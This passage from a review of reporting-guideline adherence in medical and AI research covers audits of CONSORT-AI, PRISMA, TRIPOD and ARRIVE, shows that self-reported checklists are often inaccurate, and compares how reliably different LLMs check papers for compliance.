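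Measurement error could also account for some of the improvement. On 50 trials that people had already annotated, GPT-4o-mini missed reported items more often than it marked missing ones as reported. If it missed more items in older papers, perhaps because they used different terms, reporting would have improved less than the results suggest. Four reviewers checked the model's decisions on 70 papers from all periods and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong, but the published results don't give these figures for each period.

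Randomised trials of AI seem to be better reported. Among 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI came out in 2020, the median trial covered 90% of the guideline's items. Only ten of the 65 papers mentioned using CONSORT-AI, so the guideline may not explain the high coverage. Those ten covered a median of 96% of the items, compared with 84% for papers that didn't mention any reporting guideline. Authors who look up a specialised guideline are probably more careful to begin with, so this gap likely overstates the guideline's effect.

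Trials in journals that required the original CONSORT reported a median of 92% of the CONSORT-AI items, compared with 82% in other journals. The requirement may have helped, but those journals may also have stricter editors or attract more experienced teams. Only two of the 52 journals required CONSORT-AI, and one other recommended it.

A trial can report 90% of the items on a checklist and still leave out the most important detail. Only 20% of the AI trials stated the version of the algorithm, the lowest figure for any AI-specific item and lower than the 27.6% in the radiology studies. A hospital reading one of the other trials couldn't tell whether the product on sale was the one tested.

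Systematic reviews also still have reporting gaps, despite PRISMA's wide use. Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, assembled 108 reviews in emergency medicine and rehabilitation that experts had already marked. The median review satisfied 28 of 41 main-text items and sub-items (68%) but only five of the 12 for the abstract. These figures don't show how much worse the reporting would have been without PRISMA, because there is no comparison with similar reviews written without access to it.

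Reporting of prediction models can remain incomplete when most authors don't use a guideline. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, reviewed 53 studies. Models built with conventional statistics satisfied 38.1% of TRIPOD's items, although TRIPOD had been available since 2015. Only 16 of the 53 papers reported following TRIPOD, seven included a completed checklist, and four appeared in journals that suggested using TRIPOD.

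Studies of machine-learning models did worse, satisfying 28.4% of the items in TRIPOD+AI. The comparison is unfair to them because they date from 2020 to 2023 and TRIPOD+AI came out in April 2024. The low figures for both groups also partly reflect strict scoring. Partheniadis and colleagues counted an item only if the paper reported every applicable part of it, whereas Lai and colleagues used scores between 0 and 1. A paper that reports three of an item's four parts would score 0 under the first method but could score 0.75 under a method with partial credit.

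Adherence figures from different audits are therefore as hard to compare as accuracy scores from different LLM studies. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a standard system for scoring adherence in prediction studies, partly to make comparisons between fields easier. The developers of TRIPOD-LLM and CHART could publish similar scoring systems before more teams invent their own.

### When journals require a checklist

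Only an experiment can properly separate a checklist's effect from the habits of authors who choose to use it. The largest experiment discussed here tested ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal research. Between March and June 2015, the journal PLOS One randomly assigned new manuscripts either to its normal process or to one that required authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist. Sena explains in *Impact of an Intervention to Improve Compliance With the ARRIVE Guidelines* that these authors had to give the page on which they had addressed each item.

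*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* found that none of the 1,689 manuscripts in either group fully complied with ARRIVE. Full compliance is a very demanding target, but the checklist also made little difference to individual items. Only reporting of how the animals were kept improved, from 52.1% to 74.1%, perhaps because authors can easily look up cages and feeding schedules when a journal sends them a form.

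The trial covered one journal and a different kind of research, so it can't show exactly what would happen with LLM studies. It is still better evidence on the effect of requiring a form than any of the before-and-after comparisons. A journal that only adds TRIPOD-LLM to its submission page should expect a small effect.

Having an expert check the manuscript seems to work better. In a randomised trial at BMJ Open, a researcher who knew CONSORT well evaluated how fully 12 manuscripts reported eight core items, using the authors' checklists to find the information. Another 12 manuscripts went through the usual process. Papers in the first group reported 1.43 more of the eight items on average (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). They improved mainly on outcomes, allocation concealment and blinding, which are more useful for judging a trial than its scientific background.

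Each check took an average of 87 minutes. At that rate, a journal that received 200 LLM studies a year would need about 290 hours of an expert's time. The journal could greatly reduce this time by checking only a few items, such as the model version, query dates, full prompts and scoring rule, and only in papers that had passed a first screening. An expert check still can't recover details that authors didn't save.

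Journals could fairly easily run a similar experiment on LLM studies. They could randomly assign manuscripts to a checklist alone or to a checklist plus an expert check, then have someone who doesn't know which group each paper was in score the published versions. They would need about 120 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 28% to 45% in the share of papers that report the exact model version. The two groups in the radiology comparison were roughly that size, but random assignment would make the result far more informative.

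### How a ticked box can hide an inadequate answer

A completed checklist doesn't guarantee that the paper contains the listed information. *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, by Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli, examined 118 papers that cited CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. Only 12 of them included a completed checklist, while another 70 mentioned some kind of adherence without providing one. An item-by-item comparison of the authors' claims with their papers confirmed 81% of the claims on average.

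The result was similar in radiomics, where researchers extract numerical features from scans. *Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* found that only seven of 117 papers included a completed checklist or quality score, and the reviewers could again confirm a median of 81% of the items. Authors who scored the quality of their own papers also tended to give higher scores than the reviewers did. Seven papers are too few for a precise estimate, but both results suggest that about one in five ticked items is wrong.

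Most of these authors probably weren't trying to mislead anyone. Some may have ticked an item because they had mentioned the subject, without noticing that the guideline required more detail. The form for *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* makes this easy, because it has a column for the page number but none for the answer. A page number shows where the authors addressed an item, but not how well. In the invented examples below, an author could honestly enter a page number every time.

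| Item | What the paper says on that page | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "We used GPT-4o." | Which of its dated versions the team tested |
| Prompts | "Example prompts are in the supplement." | The wording of the other prompts |
| Agreement between raters | "The raters showed good agreement." | The statistic, its value, and whether the team calculated it before the raters discussed their scores |
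| Errors | "Most errors were minor." | What counted as minor, and how many errors weren't |

A paper with these four answers could score 100% on these items in an audit that only checks whether each subject is mentioned, but 0% in a stricter audit.

Journals could improve the forms by having authors enter the answer itself. If the form had a box for the exact version identifier, both the author who wrote "GPT-4o" and the editor would see that something was missing. CHART's diagram already does this for numbers, such as the number of repeat queries. For longer answers, authors could paste the relevant sentence next to the page number. This would take a few more minutes but save reviewers from searching the paper.

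Even an accurate and complete checklist answer can describe a poor method. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of advice about mouth ulcers, the researchers used CHART to make their reporting more transparent but wrote that they didn't treat the completed checklist as validation of their evaluation. More papers should include a sentence like that, because readers can easily mistake a guideline's name in the methods section for a sign of quality.

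### Automated checking

LLMs could make checking much cheaper. Kataoka and colleagues tested ten models on ten of the reviews. The models took between half a minute and five minutes per review and cost between a fifth of a cent and about 60 US cents. Giving them the PRISMA checklist raised average accuracy from about 45% to 79%.

With the checklist, the models' accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 82.8%. The kind of mistake also matters, and overall accuracy doesn't show it. GPT-4o correctly identified 97.3% of the items that experts considered reported, but only 33.9% of those they considered missing. GPT-5 identified fewer of the reported items (77.2%) but more of the missing ones (85.7%). The table applies these rates to a typical review that reports 28 of 41 items.

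| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported items that the model passes (of 28) | 27 | 22 |
| Missing items that the model passes (of 13) | 9 | 2 |
| Apparent adherence (true figure: 68%) | 88% | 59% |

GPT-4o would make the review look much better than it is, and GPT-5 would make it look somewhat worse. An editor looking for gaps should clearly prefer GPT-5, which would find 11 of the 13. The authors could answer GPT-5's six false alarms by pointing to the right sentences, but nobody would be prompted to look for the nine gaps that GPT-4o missed.

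Kataoka and colleagues then ran another lenient model, Qwen3-Max, on a full set of 120 rehabilitation reviews. It recognised 95.1% of the reported items but only 49.3% of the missing ones. It did especially badly on PRISMA's item 10a, which requires authors to list and define their outcomes. Experts had judged this item inadequate in 68 reviews, and the model passed all 68. It may have accepted any mention of outcomes as a definition, a mistake authors can also make when they tick a box. An automated checker for LLM studies could likewise accept "safety" as an evaluation axis without a definition of an unsafe answer.

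Different models can also give the same papers very different scores. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, had three models assess 20 randomised trials from immunology journals, with identical instructions. Mean compliance scores were 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a journal had required a score of at least 90%, five of the 20 trials would have passed with ChatGPT-4o and none with the other two.

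The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper described its background and objectives. They disagreed most about whether it explained why the trial ended, how similar the treatments looked to patients and staff, and how many participants dropped out. For individual items, Cohen's kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. No person marked the 20 trials, so the study can't show which model was most accurate. ChatGPT-4o may have been too generous, or the other two too strict.

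The models had to give zero points for any item that didn't apply to a trial, while the maximum stayed at 37, which probably made things worse. CONSORT has several items about events that may never happen, such as changes to the methods after the trial began. If four items don't apply, even a perfect report can score only 33 out of 37, or 89%, and fail the 90% threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues had trouble with four items of this kind and dropped them from their analysis. A better rule would remove inapplicable items from both the score and the maximum, as Partheniadis and colleagues did for COVID-19 models.

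*AutoReporter* describes an LLM-based system that checks papers item by item. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues annotated 100 pairs of trial protocols and results papers to test such systems. There is already enough of this work for another team to plan a systematic review, described in *Artificial intelligence tools for automating assessments of reporting guideline adherence*.

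For now, an automated score is too unreliable to decide whether a journal accepts a paper. An automated checker is better suited to helping authors before they submit. It could quote the sentence that seems to satisfy each item, or flag the item if it finds none, and let the author confirm or correct the result. Editors could then focus on the items still in doubt. Any journal that uses such a tool should publish the model's version, its prompt and its error rates for each item, the same details it should expect from authors who use an LLM judge.
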